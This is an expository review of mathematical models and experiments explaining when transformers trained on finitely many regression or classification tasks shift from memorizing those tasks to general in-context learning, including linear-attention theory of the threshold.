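# Solvable models of the transition from memorizing pretraining tasks to general in-context learning

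## Two ways to predict after training on finitely many tasks

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to solve a task from examples or other data in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, will usually translate the fourth. This lets people use one model for many tasks. In-context learning is hard to explain because nobody builds the procedure into the model. The model develops it while being trained to predict the next item in a sequence.

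A model can use its prompt in two ways. It can identify which of its training tasks the prompt most resembles and apply that one, or it can infer the task from the examples in the prompt, whether or not that task appeared in training. The tasks in ordinary text are hard to list, so researchers study small artificial problems where they can count the tasks and calculate the best possible predictions. On such problems, transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, switch from the first behaviour to the second as the number of training tasks grows, and often switch back if training continues. Several groups have since derived these switches from mathematical models.

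### The common set-up

Much of this work follows the design in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). A task is a vector w of d numbers, where d is the task dimension. A prompt contains L example pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_L, y_L), where L is the context length, and then one more input x, whose label a transformer must predict. Each input has independent standard normal coordinates. Each label is y = w·x + ε, where the noise ε is normal with mean zero and variance σ². The transformer predicts the label of every input in the prompt, so one prompt trains it on contexts of many lengths. The main experiments used d = 8, prompts of 16 pairs and σ² = 0.25.

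Before training, the experimenters draw M weight vectors from the standard normal distribution in d dimensions and keep them fixed. These are the pretraining tasks, and M is the task diversity. For each training prompt, they pick one of the M vectors at random and generate new inputs and new noise, so the same tasks recur throughout training but practically no prompt repeats. A standard run of 500,000 steps with 256 prompts per step uses N = 128 million prompts, an average of 125,000 per task when M = 1,024.

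The model is tested separately on new prompts from the M training tasks and on prompts from tasks newly drawn from the normal distribution. The error on the newly drawn tasks is the novel-task loss.

The same setup applies to other kinds of data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) states it in general form and applies it to balls drawn from urns of unknown composition, linear regression and classification. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) uses biased dice, regression and Markov chains, which are random sequences where the next state depends only on the current one. The classification version differs slightly because each task is a single item with its label, and one prompt mixes many of them.

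### The two optimal predictors

Training pushes the model to minimize its average squared error. For a given context, meaning the L pairs and the new input x, the expected squared error of a prediction f splits into two parts:

expected (f − y)² = (f − ȳ)² + variance of y

Here ȳ is the mean of y given the context. The variance does not depend on f, so the best prediction is ȳ. Since the noise has mean zero, ȳ equals ŵ·x, where ŵ is the mean of the weight vector w given the context.

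Bayes' rule gives that mean. The probability of a weight vector w after seeing the context is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the observed labels. With normal noise, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−R(w) / 2σ²), where R(w) is the total squared error of w on the L pairs, the sum of (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)². The two predictors differ only in their prior.

Training prompts come from the M frozen tasks, each with probability 1/M. With that prior the mean is a weighted sum:

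ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_M w_M, where pᵢ = exp(−R(wᵢ) / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−R(wⱼ) / 2σ²)

The memorizing predictor, which Raventós and colleagues call dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), averages the stored weight vectors, giving the most weight to those that fit the context best. With no examples, it returns the plain average of the M tasks' vectors.

Novel tasks come from the standard normal distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−‖w‖² / 2). Multiplying by the likelihood and taking logarithms gives, up to a constant, −R(w) / 2σ² − ‖w‖² / 2. That expression is quadratic in w, so the distribution of w given the context is again normal and its mean lies at its peak. Let X be the matrix with the L context inputs as rows, **y** the column of their labels and I the identity matrix. Setting the gradient to zero gives (XᵀX + σ²I)w = Xᵀ**y**, and hence

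ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀ**y**

This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero. The strength of the penalty is the noise variance. Ridge regression is the generalizing predictor for this problem, and its formula doesn't include any of the M tasks. For independent tokens, such as rolls of a die with unknown bias, the same reasoning gives a rule that adds one to each token's count in the prompt.

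### Two tasks worked by hand

Take d = 1 and M = 2, with stored tasks w = +1 and w = −1 and noise variance 0.25. The context is a single pair, x = 1 and y = 0.5.

The label should be 1 under w = +1 and −1 under w = −1, so the squared errors are 0.25 and 2.25. Dividing by 2σ² = 0.5 gives exponents of −0.5 and −4.5. The raw weights are therefore 0.607 and 0.011, which normalize to 0.982 and 0.018. The memorizing predictor estimates w as 0.982 − 0.018, or about 0.96. Ridge regression gives (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

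Each answer is correct for its own prior. If w can only be +1 or −1, a label of 0.5 is almost certainly a noisy 1. If w is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the best guess is somewhat below 0.5.

The two estimates still differ with more data. If the context held ten copies of the same pair, ridge regression would give 5 / 10.25 = 0.49, while the memorizing estimate would be 1 to many decimal places. If the prompt came from a new task with w = 0.5, a longer prompt would only move the memorizing estimate closer to the wrong value of 1.

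For the single pair discussed earlier, suppose the next input is x = 1 and leave out the unavoidable label noise. If there are only two tasks, the expected squared error is 0.07 for the memorizing predictor and 0.39 for ridge regression. If tasks are normally distributed, the error is 0.52 for the memorizing predictor and 0.20 for ridge regression. In both cases, using the wrong predictor adds 0.32 to the error, which is the squared distance between the two estimates.

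### Why generalization is a puzzle

That penalty follows from a general rule. On training prompts, any predictor's expected loss equals the memorizing predictor's expected loss plus the average squared difference between their predictions. For any finite M, ridge regression's predictions differ from the memorizing predictor's, so its expected training loss is higher.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that, for a fixed context, the memorizing estimate converges to the ridge estimate as M grows, so ridge regression is approximately optimal at large M. For every finite M, though, specializing to the M tasks still lowers the expected loss. The gain comes mostly from short contexts, especially those with fewer pairs than the task has dimensions. Both estimates converge to the true weight vector when given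 a long enough context from a pretraining task.

Raventós and colleagues found that, past a certain finite number of training tasks, transformers predicted new tasks about as well as ridge regression did, while the memorizing predictor was still much worse. Matching ridge regression at that point left the transformers with a training loss above the achievable minimum.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call this situation paradoxical. Once the noise averages out, the training labels define the memorizing predictor, so a learner that fully succeeded at its training objective would treat every prompt as coming from a training task. More training data, the usual remedy for poor generalization, doesn't obviously help when the extra prompts come from the same M tasks, because they only determine the memorizing predictor more exactly. Turnbull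 and Simon see a parallel in diffusion models, the image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. A diffusion model that reached the exact optimum on a finite training set could produce nothing new, so it too must fall short of that optimum to generalize.

So a model that generalizes has not reached the optimum of its objective, and a theory has to explain why. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that limited capacity, the natural explanation, leaves much unexplained. A network that cannot store M weight vectors could underfit in many ways, and limited capacity does not by itself explain why it learns the one solution that matches the distribution the tasks came from. It also does not explain why some networks generalize first and memorize later, since those networks evidently had enough capacity to memorize.

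### What the memorizing predictor stores

The memorizing predictor stores M tasks rather than the training data itself, and it handles new prompts from those tasks as well as any predictor could. For the Markov-chain version, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes memorization as identifying which stored chain produced the prompt and retrieving that chain's transition probabilities, even if the prompt never appeared in training. Identifying a stored chain takes a shorter prompt than estimating an unknown one, but the network has to store every chain in its weights.

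Cagnetta and Christensen (*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, 2026) find the label misleading for this reason. In their problem, the tasks are topics, each a fixed distribution over words, and the training sequences are documents. The predictor stores the topics but none of the documents, and they count its success on new documents as its own form of generalization. They prefer "specialised", a term from research on student networks trained on data generated by a teacher network, where the student's hidden units come to align with the teacher's.

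The older word still has some merit, because the M tasks are a finite sample from a continuous distribution, and a predictor that treats the sample as the whole distribution is memorizing at the level of tasks. Turnbull and Simon make the same distinction, between a prior equal to the sample and a prior equal to the population it was drawn from.

Yan and colleagues call the two predictors "Bayesian task retrieval" and "extrapolative task learning". Work on classification often contrasts "in-weights learning" with "in-context learning", which is misleading because both predictors adapt to the prompt without changing the weights, yet only the generalizing one is called "in-context". The term "Bayesian" is also confusing. Raventós and colleagues call the generalizing behaviour non-Bayesian in their title because it departs from the optimum for the pretraining tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply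 that ridge regression is also Bayes-optimal, but for the distribution that produced the tasks. The two groups agree on the mathematics but disagree about which prior should determine whether a predictor is called Bayesian.

### What makes a model solvable

Physicists get much of their intuition from systems simple enough to calculate, such as the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that deep learning has a growing number of such systems. A model of the switch between memorizing and generalizing is solvable in this sense if equations with stated approximations give its learning curve or its critical task count M*, the number of pretraining tasks at which the switch happens. Some of the equations also need measured inputs, and the number of these inputs varies considerably between models.

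*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) is at the strict end. It studies a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the operation transformers use to compare the items in a prompt. The layer's prediction is linear in the trainable weights θ, so the squared loss is quadratic, and gradient descent in very small steps follows the equation dθ/dt = b − Aθ. The training data and the regularization strength determine the matrix A and the vector b. The equation has an exact solution, which gives the training and test errors at every moment. Each training prompt here has its own task, so M equals N.

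Turnbull and Simon analyse kernel regression, which amounts to a linear fit on a fixed set of features. They replace the kernel with a simpler one, assume that its coefficients fall steeply as polynomial degree increases, and compute part of the solution numerically, but they fit nothing to training curves. Simon and colleagues observe that theories with fixed features often overestimate how much data a real network needs, because real networks learn new features as they train.

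Cagnetta and Christensen calculate how much data an ideal Bayesian learner needs, without modeling the network. They then compare the result with transformers, without adjusting any parameters to make it fit. They acknowledge they have not proved that their estimate for the generalizing predictor applies to a trained transformer.

Wurgaft and colleagues give a closed formula for the transformer's predictions throughout training, but it contains three constants that they fit to the transformer's own outputs. The formula also requires the complexity of each predictor, which they estimate by compressing the predictor's code and data with standard software. Cagnetta and Christensen call this approach phenomenological, but the same formula covers urns, regression and classification.

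## The experiments the models have to explain

The problem emerged from a few experiments published between 2022 and 2024. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) ran the earliest, in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made thousands of classification tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied every image by the same random matrix, which scrambles the pixels in a fixed way, and permuted the ten labels. A transformer received a sequence of up to 100 scrambled images and predicted each image's label from the labelled examples before it.

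When trained on few tasks, the transformer was accurate from the first image and did not improve with further examples. When trained on more tasks, it became more accurate as it saw more examples in the prompt, but only on tasks from training. It needed at least 2^13 = 8,192 training tasks to improve on new tasks as well, including tasks made from pictures of clothing instead of digits.

Near that last switch, the outcome depended on chance. Kirsch and colleagues trained a smaller transformer with 32 random seeds at each of several task counts. A seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights. The final training losses formed two clusters, one of memorizing networks and one of generalizing networks, with almost nothing in between. Some runs began to generalize at about 6,000 tasks, and all of them did at larger counts. Averaging over seeds would therefore make the change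 look gradual, even though it was abrupt in individual networks.

In this experiment, the generalizing runs had lower training loss than the memorizing runs. The memorizing runs got worse as M grew, which Kirsch and colleagues attributed to the network's fixed capacity for storing tasks. One would roughly expect training to switch to a solution with lower loss. The harder puzzle became apparent only on a problem where the best achievable training loss is known.

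### Regression with known optima

Raventós and colleagues chose linear regression because it has formulas for both optimal predictors, so they could compare a trained network with each. Using the set-up described earlier, with d = 8 and L = 16, they trained transformers on up to 2^20 (about a million) tasks. Their base network followed the GPT-2 design, with 8 layers, 2 attention heads and 128 numbers to represent each token. A smaller network had 4 layers and 64 numbers per token.

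To measure how far a network was from a given predictor, they ran both on the same prompts and computed

Δ = average of (f − g)² / d

Here f is the network's prediction, g is the predictor's, and the average is over prompts and all 16 positions in each prompt. Δ is zero if the two predictions always agree. They computed Δ for the memorizing predictor and for ridge regression, using prompts from the training tasks and from novel tasks.

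In the standard runs, networks trained on up to about 64 tasks had nearly the same loss as the memorizing predictor. For networks trained on more tasks, the loss moved gradually towards that of ridge regression. The memorizing predictor's loss also moves towards that of ridge regression as the number of tasks grows, but much more slowly. On its own, this gradual change could just mean that networks with many tasks had not trained long enough to learn them all.

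To test the effect of more data per task, Raventós and colleagues held the number of pretraining tasks, M, fixed and raised the batch size from 256 prompts to 512 and then 1,024, always training for 500,000 steps. The extra prompts brought networks closer to the memorizing predictor, as expected, but only when M was below a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Above it, they brought networks closer to ridge regression on both training and novel tasks. In this experiment, M* is that threshold.

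Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold. Runs with the same M and the same total number of training sequences N behaved alike, whether the sequences came in many small batches or fewer large ones. Prompts per task were not scarce either, since a standard run at M = 2^14 supplies about 7,800 for each task.

If extra data pushes networks in opposite directions below and above M*, the change between the two behaviours must steepen as data grows. Raventós and colleagues infer that with unlimited data per task it would become a true jump, a phase transition in the physicist's sense. They extrapolate this from finite runs, which do not rule out a drift towards memorizing in much longer training.

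The small network's threshold was near 2^11.5, or about 2,900 tasks, and did not move when Raventós and colleagues increased the training data eightfold. In runs of 2 million steps with up to 2^10 tasks, the distance between the network's predictions and those of ridge regression on new tasks fell to a minimum, then rose as the network approached the memorizing predictor. The training step at which the minimum occurred grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of pretraining tasks, so doubling M delayed it by a factor of about 1.4. Above 2^10 tasks, the distance was still falling when training ended, past the step where this formula placed the minimum. Raventós and colleagues interpret this as a change in the learning dynamics rather than a lack of training, but note that the finite runs and decaying learning rate could hide a later rise.

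Another possibility is that a network trained on many tasks stores them imprecisely. To test this, the researchers blurred the memorizing predictor by replacing each stored weight vector with a small normal distribution around it, choosing the width that gave the lowest loss on novel tasks. Networks trained on 2^13 or more tasks still beat the blurred predictor on novel tasks. The researchers also tested networks on weight vectors partway between two training tasks. At the midpoint, a network trained on 2^5 tasks did as badly as the memorizing predictor, one trained on 2^10 did better but still worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 2^15 matched ridge regression.

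The word "non-Bayesian" in their title refers to a 2021 proposal by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues that in-context learning is Bayesian inference over the tasks in the pretraining data. In this theory, training gives the network a prior over those tasks, and the prompt picks out the relevant ones. For regression on M fixed tasks, the theory predicts the memorizing predictor. Raventós and colleagues found that predictor at low M, but above M* more data moved the networks towards ridge regression. They suggest that the cause is some implicit regularization (a bias in the training process towards certain solutions), but they do not identify it.

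### What moves the threshold

Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment at d = 8, 16 and 32 with a larger network, adjusting the noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The thresholds were near 2^14, 2^15 and 2^16, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension. The threshold therefore grew roughly linearly with d, while the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible weight vectors grows exponentially. At M = 2^20, the network stayed about equally close to ridge regression at every dimension they tried, while the memorizing predictor moved further from it as d increased.

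This test does not isolate the effect of the task dimension d. Raventós and colleagues set the context length L to 2d throughout, so L doubled whenever d did, and either change could have raised the threshold.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, varied L separately in a classification problem. Each item is a random vector with one of two labels, and the training set contains M item-label pairs. A prompt holds L labelled items followed by an unlabelled copy of one of them. The network can either memorize every label or find the matching item in the prompt and copy its label. With L = 100, a one-layer transformer switched from memorizing to copying when M was near 10,000. Across context lengths, this threshold M* grew roughly as L^1.41, so doubling L multiplied it by about 2.7.

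This may not apply to regression. In the copying problem, a longer prompt adds irrelevant items around the one useful match, but in regression every extra pair gives information about the task.

Nguyen and Reddy also trained about 250 networks with different seeds close to M* to test the role of chance. Most either learned to copy fairly early or still had not learned to when training ended at about 450,000 iterations. Kirsch and colleagues found the same split in a much more complex network trained on different data.

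Network size has a less consistent effect. In the regression experiments, extra layers or wider embeddings raised the small network's threshold, but wider embeddings did not change the base network's threshold. Capacity seems to affect the threshold only up to a point, at least over the range tested. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, lowered the threshold. It also made networks above the threshold match ridge regression less closely.

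### Generalizing first, memorizing later

The rise and fall that Raventós and colleagues saw in their small networks became a subject of its own. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained the same 8-layer network on nearly the same regression problem, with L = 15, and tracked the novel-task loss throughout training. What happened depended on M:

| Pretraining tasks | Novel-task loss during training |
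|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | never improves |
| 16 to 64 | improves somewhat, ends at the memorizing predictor's level |
| 128 to 2,048 | falls to the level of ridge regression, then rises and ends between the two predictors |
| 4,096 and more | reaches the level of ridge regression and stays there |

Panwar and colleagues call the later rise "forgetting". For 16 to 64 tasks, they report no forgetting in their main text, but in their appendix they describe a partial improvement that the network then loses. In the third group, the network can match ridge regression very closely. With 256 tasks, it did so at every prompt length at its best point in training.

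Panwar and colleagues' boundary of 4,096 tasks is at most a quarter of the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found for the same network. Panwar and colleagues measured the loss at the end of a run of fixed length, while Raventós and colleagues tested whether more data would move the network towards ridge regression or away from it. With 2^13 tasks, a network can finish its run with the same loss as ridge regression even though more data would push it towards memorizing. Anyone comparing a predicted M* with a measured threshold has to say which of the two measurements they mean.

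Forgetting occurred across different network sizes and learning rates, and it was stronger at higher d. With 2^8 to 2^11 tasks, larger networks forgot more. Panwar and colleagues speculate that the cause is a bias toward simple solutions. On their account, the network learns a normal distribution first because it is simpler than a list of several hundred arbitrary vectors. A list of two or four vectors is simpler still, which would explain why networks trained on so few tasks memorize from the start. They did not test this explanation by measuring simplicity.

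Carroll and colleagues later reproduced the effect in two-layer transformers and named it "transient ridge". They treated each network's outputs during training as a path and projected all the paths onto one plane. At intermediate M, the paths bend towards ridge regression before turning to the memorizing predictor, and the bend gets stronger as M approaches the threshold.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the same order of events in image classification. They used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and gave each of 1,600 characters a permanent label. A prompt contained eight labelled images and a ninth to classify. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy the label from the prompt or recall it from training.

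Two tests distinguish copying from recall. In the first, the experimenters relabel the characters at random as 0 or 1, so only copying works and guessing scores 50%. In the second, none of the eight images matches the ninth, so only recall works.

Accuracy on the copying test rose and then declined, while accuracy on the recall test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, whereas earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped at 500,000, before copying accuracy peaked. The decline surprised them because copying already solves every training prompt. They conjecture that attention never singles out the matching images perfectly, so recall reaches a slightly lower loss after very long training.

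The number of classes mattered here as the number of tasks does in regression. Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 images each. The one with 12,800 characters and 20 images per character gave a higher peak and a slower decline than the one with 1,600 characters and 160 images per character. A moderate penalty on large weights prevented the decline for as long as they trained. Depth had no consistent effect. They ran only two seeds per experiment, enough to establish the rise and fall but too few to show much about variation between runs.

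### The same switch in modular arithmetic

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem with exact answers. Each task is a pair of whole numbers (a, b), both from 0 to 28, that sets the rule z = ax + by mod 29, the remainder when ax + by is divided by 29. There are 29² = 841 possible tasks. A prompt lists up to 32 examples of x, y and z, and the transformer predicts each z without being given a or b.

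Six-layer networks solved new tasks only when trained on about 256 tasks or more, roughly 30% of all possible tasks. As M increased, accuracy rose on new tasks but fell on the training tasks. At 256 tasks, accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell during training. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this also happens in four-layer networks: one caption rules it out, but an appendix reports it.) Raising the modulus from 29 to 37 or 47 makes the problem harder, and the networks then needed more tasks.

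The networks that generalized had learned to do arithmetic on the examples. Given the example x = 1, y = 2, z = 5, a network can triple all three numbers to get the answer 15 for x = 3, y = 6. Two-layer networks mostly relied on scaling a single example in this way. With around ten examples, four-layer networks could also add multiples of several examples, which lets them answer inputs that are not a multiple of any one example.

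He and colleagues explain the switch by capacity, arguing that a network that cannot store all the tasks has to work out the rule from the prompt. Their transient case raises the difficulty noted earlier, since the six-layer network with 256 tasks generalized first and still ended up memorizing. They suggest that circuits for memorizing and for generalizing compete, but they do not derive when either should prevail. The threshold also comes from rather special training. He and colleagues chose the training tasks in a regular pattern and had to include every task equally often in each batch, because otherwise the networks would not learn.

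### Facts a theory should reproduce

These experiments leave a fairly definite set of targets, though not all of them rest on equally good evidence.

1. Trained networks switch from memorizing to generalizing at a finite M*, while the memorizing predictor itself is still poor on novel tasks. In regression the switch sharpens as data per task grows.
2. M* depends on the problem's dimensions. In regression it roughly doubles when d and L double together, and nobody in this group of experiments separated the two. In item-label classification it grows as about L^1.41.
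3. Near M*, runs that differ only in their random seed end up either memorizing or generalizing, and rarely in between. The evidence for this comes from classification.
4. At intermediate M, networks generalize before they memorize. The novel-task loss falls and later rises while the training loss keeps improving, and in small regression networks the turn comes later as M grows, at a step proportional to about M^0.47.

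## Linear attention and a threshold set by task dimension

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) analyses a single linear attention layer that learns regression from prompts based on M tasks. This model is simple enough to solve almost completely, but it still shows a switch at a finite M*. The layer's predictions on new tasks improve sharply once M exceeds the task dimension d.

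### Attention without the softmax

An attention layer updates each item in a prompt using the other items. It multiplies each item by three trainable matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies one item's query by another's key to get a score, and sums the values weighted by these scores. Before summing, standard transformers apply the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, while linear attention uses the raw scores.

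For regression, the prompt becomes a table with one column per example pair, the input's d coordinates above and its label below. The last column holds the new input x with a zero in place of the missing label, and the layer's output in that position is its prediction. Many of the parameters have no effect on this output. Lu and colleagues set some others to zero, because the data have no special direction for those parameters to pick out. Apart from a small correction that depends on the average squared label, this leaves

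ŷ = xᵀΓu, where u = (d/L)(y₁x₁ + … + y_L x_L)

Here Γ is a trainable d × d matrix and u is a vector that summarizes the prompt.

The vector u is a rough estimate of the task. Lu and colleagues give each input coordinate a variance of 1/d instead of 1, so w·x has variance 1 whatever the dimension. The product yᵢxᵢ then has mean w/d, so u has mean w. In any one prompt, each coordinate of u has a random error with variance of about q = (1 + σ²)d/L. If Γ were the identity matrix, the layer would use u, uncorrected, as its estimate of w.

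The prediction is the sum of all the terms Γⱼₖxⱼuₖ, so it is linear in the entries of Γ. Training the layer is therefore a linear regression with d² features, each the product of one coordinate of x and one of u. Lu and colleagues add a penalty on the squared entries of Γ, which makes it a ridge regression with an exact solution. This regression fits Γ to the N training prompts. The generalizing predictor is also a ridge regression, but it estimates w from the L pairs in a single prompt. The training prompts here are a fixed dataset, and training continues until Γ fits them as well as possible.

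### The scaling limit

Lu and colleagues let d, L, M and N go to infinity while holding L/d, M/d and N/d² constant. L should grow like d because estimating a vector with d coordinates takes a number of examples proportional to d. M should too, because estimating how the tasks spread out over d directions takes a number of tasks proportional to d. N should grow like d² because Γ has about d² entries to learn.

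In this limit, the random losses converge to fixed values that depend only on the three ratios, the noise variance, and the penalty. Some steps of the derivation rely on heuristic arguments from random matrix theory, but the formulas closely match simulations at d = 100.

The ratio N/d² has its own threshold at 1, where the number of prompts equals the number of parameters. With a vanishing penalty, the loss on new prompts rises sharply as N approaches d² and then falls again. This is double descent, a familiar effect in linear regression, and a larger penalty flattens the peak.

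### Why the threshold is at M = d

The threshold in M comes from simpler algebra if N is very large compared with d². Since x is independent of the rest of the prompt, the expected loss is σ² plus the average of ‖w − Γu‖² / d. Let S be the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ over the M pretraining tasks. This matrix records how strongly the tasks extend in each direction. For long prompts, the average of wuᵀ is S and the average of uuᵀ is about S + qI. Setting the gradient to zero gives

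Γ = S(S + qI)⁻¹

Along a direction where S has eigenvalue s, the trained layer multiplies u by s / (s + q). It mostly keeps u in directions where the pretraining tasks vary a lot and shrinks it in the rest. If no pretraining task has a component in some direction, then s = 0 and the layer sets u to zero along that direction.

When M is below d, the M random pretraining task vectors span only M of the d dimensions. As prompts get longer, q goes to zero and Γ approaches the projection onto that span. This projection leaves pretraining tasks unchanged but removes the part of a new task that lies outside the span. On average, that part accounts for a fraction 1 − M/d of the new task's squared length, and losing it adds 1 − M/d to the loss on that task. Once M reaches d, the pretraining tasks span the whole space and the extra loss disappears.

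Lu and colleagues measure this with a gap, defined as the novel-task loss minus the loss on new prompts from the pretraining tasks. The generalizing predictor has a gap of zero, since its formula does not involve the pretraining tasks. For linear attention, when L/d and N/d² are both very large and the penalty is negligible, the gap is

(1 − M/d) × (1 + σ²/(1 + σ²) × Ld/N) if M < d, and 0 if M > d

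The second factor comes from fitting noise. In a direction where the pretraining tasks have no component, the features contain only the small random error in u. Ridge regression with almost no penalty can put large weights on these features to fit the noise in the labels, and the model then makes badly wrong predictions on new tasks that have a component in that direction. Longer prompts make these features smaller and the spurious weights larger. Below the threshold, lengthening the prompts without adding training data can therefore make predictions on new tasks worse.

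The gap has a corner at M = d only in this limit. At a fixed ratio L/d it declines smoothly, because the smallest eigenvalues of S are still close to zero when M is just above d. At M = 4d they range from about 0.25 to 2.25, and they approach 1 as M grows. For L = 10d, σ² = 0.01 and unlimited training prompts, the formulas of Lu and colleagues give these values:

| M/d | Loss on pretraining tasks | Novel-task loss | Gap |
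|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.034 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.559 | 0.503 |
| 1 | 0.084 | 0.229 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.119 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.002 |

The loss on pretraining tasks increases with M because, with few tasks, the layer can filter out any part of u outside their span. This advantage disappears as the span fills the space.

A layer can have a small gap and still predict poorly. One that always predicted zero would have a loss of about 1.01 on both kinds of task, and so a gap of about zero. In the last row of the table, linear attention is above the threshold and does about equally well on old and new tasks. But its loss is about 0.10, while ridge regression, the generalizing predictor, would reach 0.011 on the same prompts. Ridge regression does better because it corrects for the particular inputs in each prompt, whereas linear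 attention has to apply the same Γ to every prompt.

### The memorizing predictor closes its gap far more slowly

The memorizing predictor also has a gap between its loss on new tasks and its loss on pretraining tasks, and Lu and colleagues calculate how this gap shrinks as the number of stored tasks, M, grows. With a very long prompt, the predictor puts all its weight on the stored task nearest to the true one. This is an exact match for a pretraining task, but for a new task the predictor has an extra loss equal to the squared distance from that task to the nearest of M random points, divided by d.

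In high dimensions, even the nearest point is far away. With d = 100 and M = 1,000, the gap is about 1.4, so the predictor does worse on new tasks than always answering zero would. Linear attention has a gap of 0.002 in the table at the same ratio, M/d = 10.

For large M, the memorizing predictor's gap shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/(d−1)), so reaching any fixed small gap requires a number of tasks exponential in d. At d = 100, halving the gap means multiplying M by 2^49.5, or roughly 800 trillion. The gap for linear attention shrinks in proportion to 1/M, so doubling the number of tasks halves it. The linear attention layer needs only enough tasks to estimate S, whereas the memorizing predictor needs a stored task near every task it might be tested on.

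### Tests on transformers with softmax

Lu and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers to see whether the same ratios matter. One had two blocks, each with softmax attention followed by a small feed-forward network. They trained it at d = 20, 40 and 80, with L = d and N = 10d², and plotted its gap against M/d. The three curves roughly coincided, which supports M/d as the right variable. The gap dropped towards zero somewhat before M/d = 1, and they suggest that a more powerful network may need fewer tasks than the linear layer.

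They tested the N/d² ratio separately by finding the dataset size above which networks can no longer fit their training data exactly. This size grew as d^1.66 for softmax attention alone and about d^2.1 for deeper networks; the predicted growth was d². They do not expect double descent in large language models, which see most of their training data only once.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Raventós and colleagues, whose thresholds were near 2,000 tasks per dimension. The two groups measured different things, but that does not fully explain the disagreement. With d = 8 and 64 tasks, M/d is 8. Linear attention would have almost no gap at that ratio, yet the transformers of Raventós and colleagues nearly matched the memorizing predictor in that setting.

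The amount of training probably matters. Lu and colleagues trained their networks on 64,000 different prompts at d = 80, while Raventós and colleagues used 128 million in their standard runs. A small network trained on a few hundred prompts per task may never learn to recognize individual tasks, and it would then resemble the linear layer because it lacked data. Holding M/d fixed at a value such as 8 and increasing N by several orders of magnitude would settle this, but neither group ran that experiment.

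### Tasks that use only some directions

The argument about spans suggests that d matters only because the tasks fill all d dimensions. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) confirm this in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. They draw the pretraining tasks from a normal distribution with an arbitrary covariance matrix, so tasks can vary more in some directions than others, and they let the test tasks have a different covariance.

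In the same limit of long prompts and plentiful data, the corner moves to M/d = r/d, where r is the rank of the pretraining covariance, meaning the number of directions in which tasks vary at all. In other words, M* = r. If tasks in 80 dimensions vary in only 40 of them, then 40 tasks span everything that the distribution can produce, and further tasks add no new direction. Letey and colleagues checked the full-rank and half-rank cases in simulations at d = 80 and found the corner in the predicted place for five different test distributions. (For tasks that vary equally in every direction, their formula reduces to the one above, with the ratio Ld/N where the earlier paper prints its inverse.)

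The test tasks do not affect the position of the corner, but they do affect the loss beyond it. If the pretraining tasks use half of the directions and the test tasks use all of them equally, the layer cannot recover about half of the signal, however large M becomes. The rank also counts a direction in which tasks hardly vary the same as any other, even though with prompts of ordinary length the layer suppresses every direction whose eigenvalue is small compared with q.

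In simulations with d = 120 and L = 240, Letey and colleagues tested the layer on tasks along a single direction. When that direction was poorly represented in pretraining, the novel-task loss could rise as the number of pretraining tasks, M, grew. When tasks were scarce, pretraining on a distribution more concentrated than the test distribution could help, because the layer then learned a few important directions well instead of many badly.

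Their formula contains a measure of the mismatch between pretraining and test tasks. At d = 20, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the losses of a two-layer softmax transformer. A direct comparison of the two covariance matrices, which ignores the limited number of tasks and the length of the prompt, reached 0.96, so the result supports the general idea more than the exact formula.

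### The training trajectory

Lu and colleagues and Letey and colleagues solve for the weights at the end of training. Bai and Huang solve for every moment before it. The layer's weights θ follow the equation dθ/dt = b − Aθ given earlier. Along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue a, the weight z moves from its starting value z(0) to its final value b̃/a, where b̃ is the component of b in that direction:

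z(t) = b̃/a + (z(0) − b̃/a)e^(−at)

The layer learns directions with large a quickly and those with small a slowly.

The matrix A equals H + λI, where λ is the strength of the weight decay and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the unpenalized loss. H is an average of N terms, one per training prompt, and each term adds curvature in only one direction. With d = 10 the layer has d(d + 1) = 110 relevant weights, so 10 prompts leave at least 100 directions in which the loss is flat and the data do not constrain the weights.

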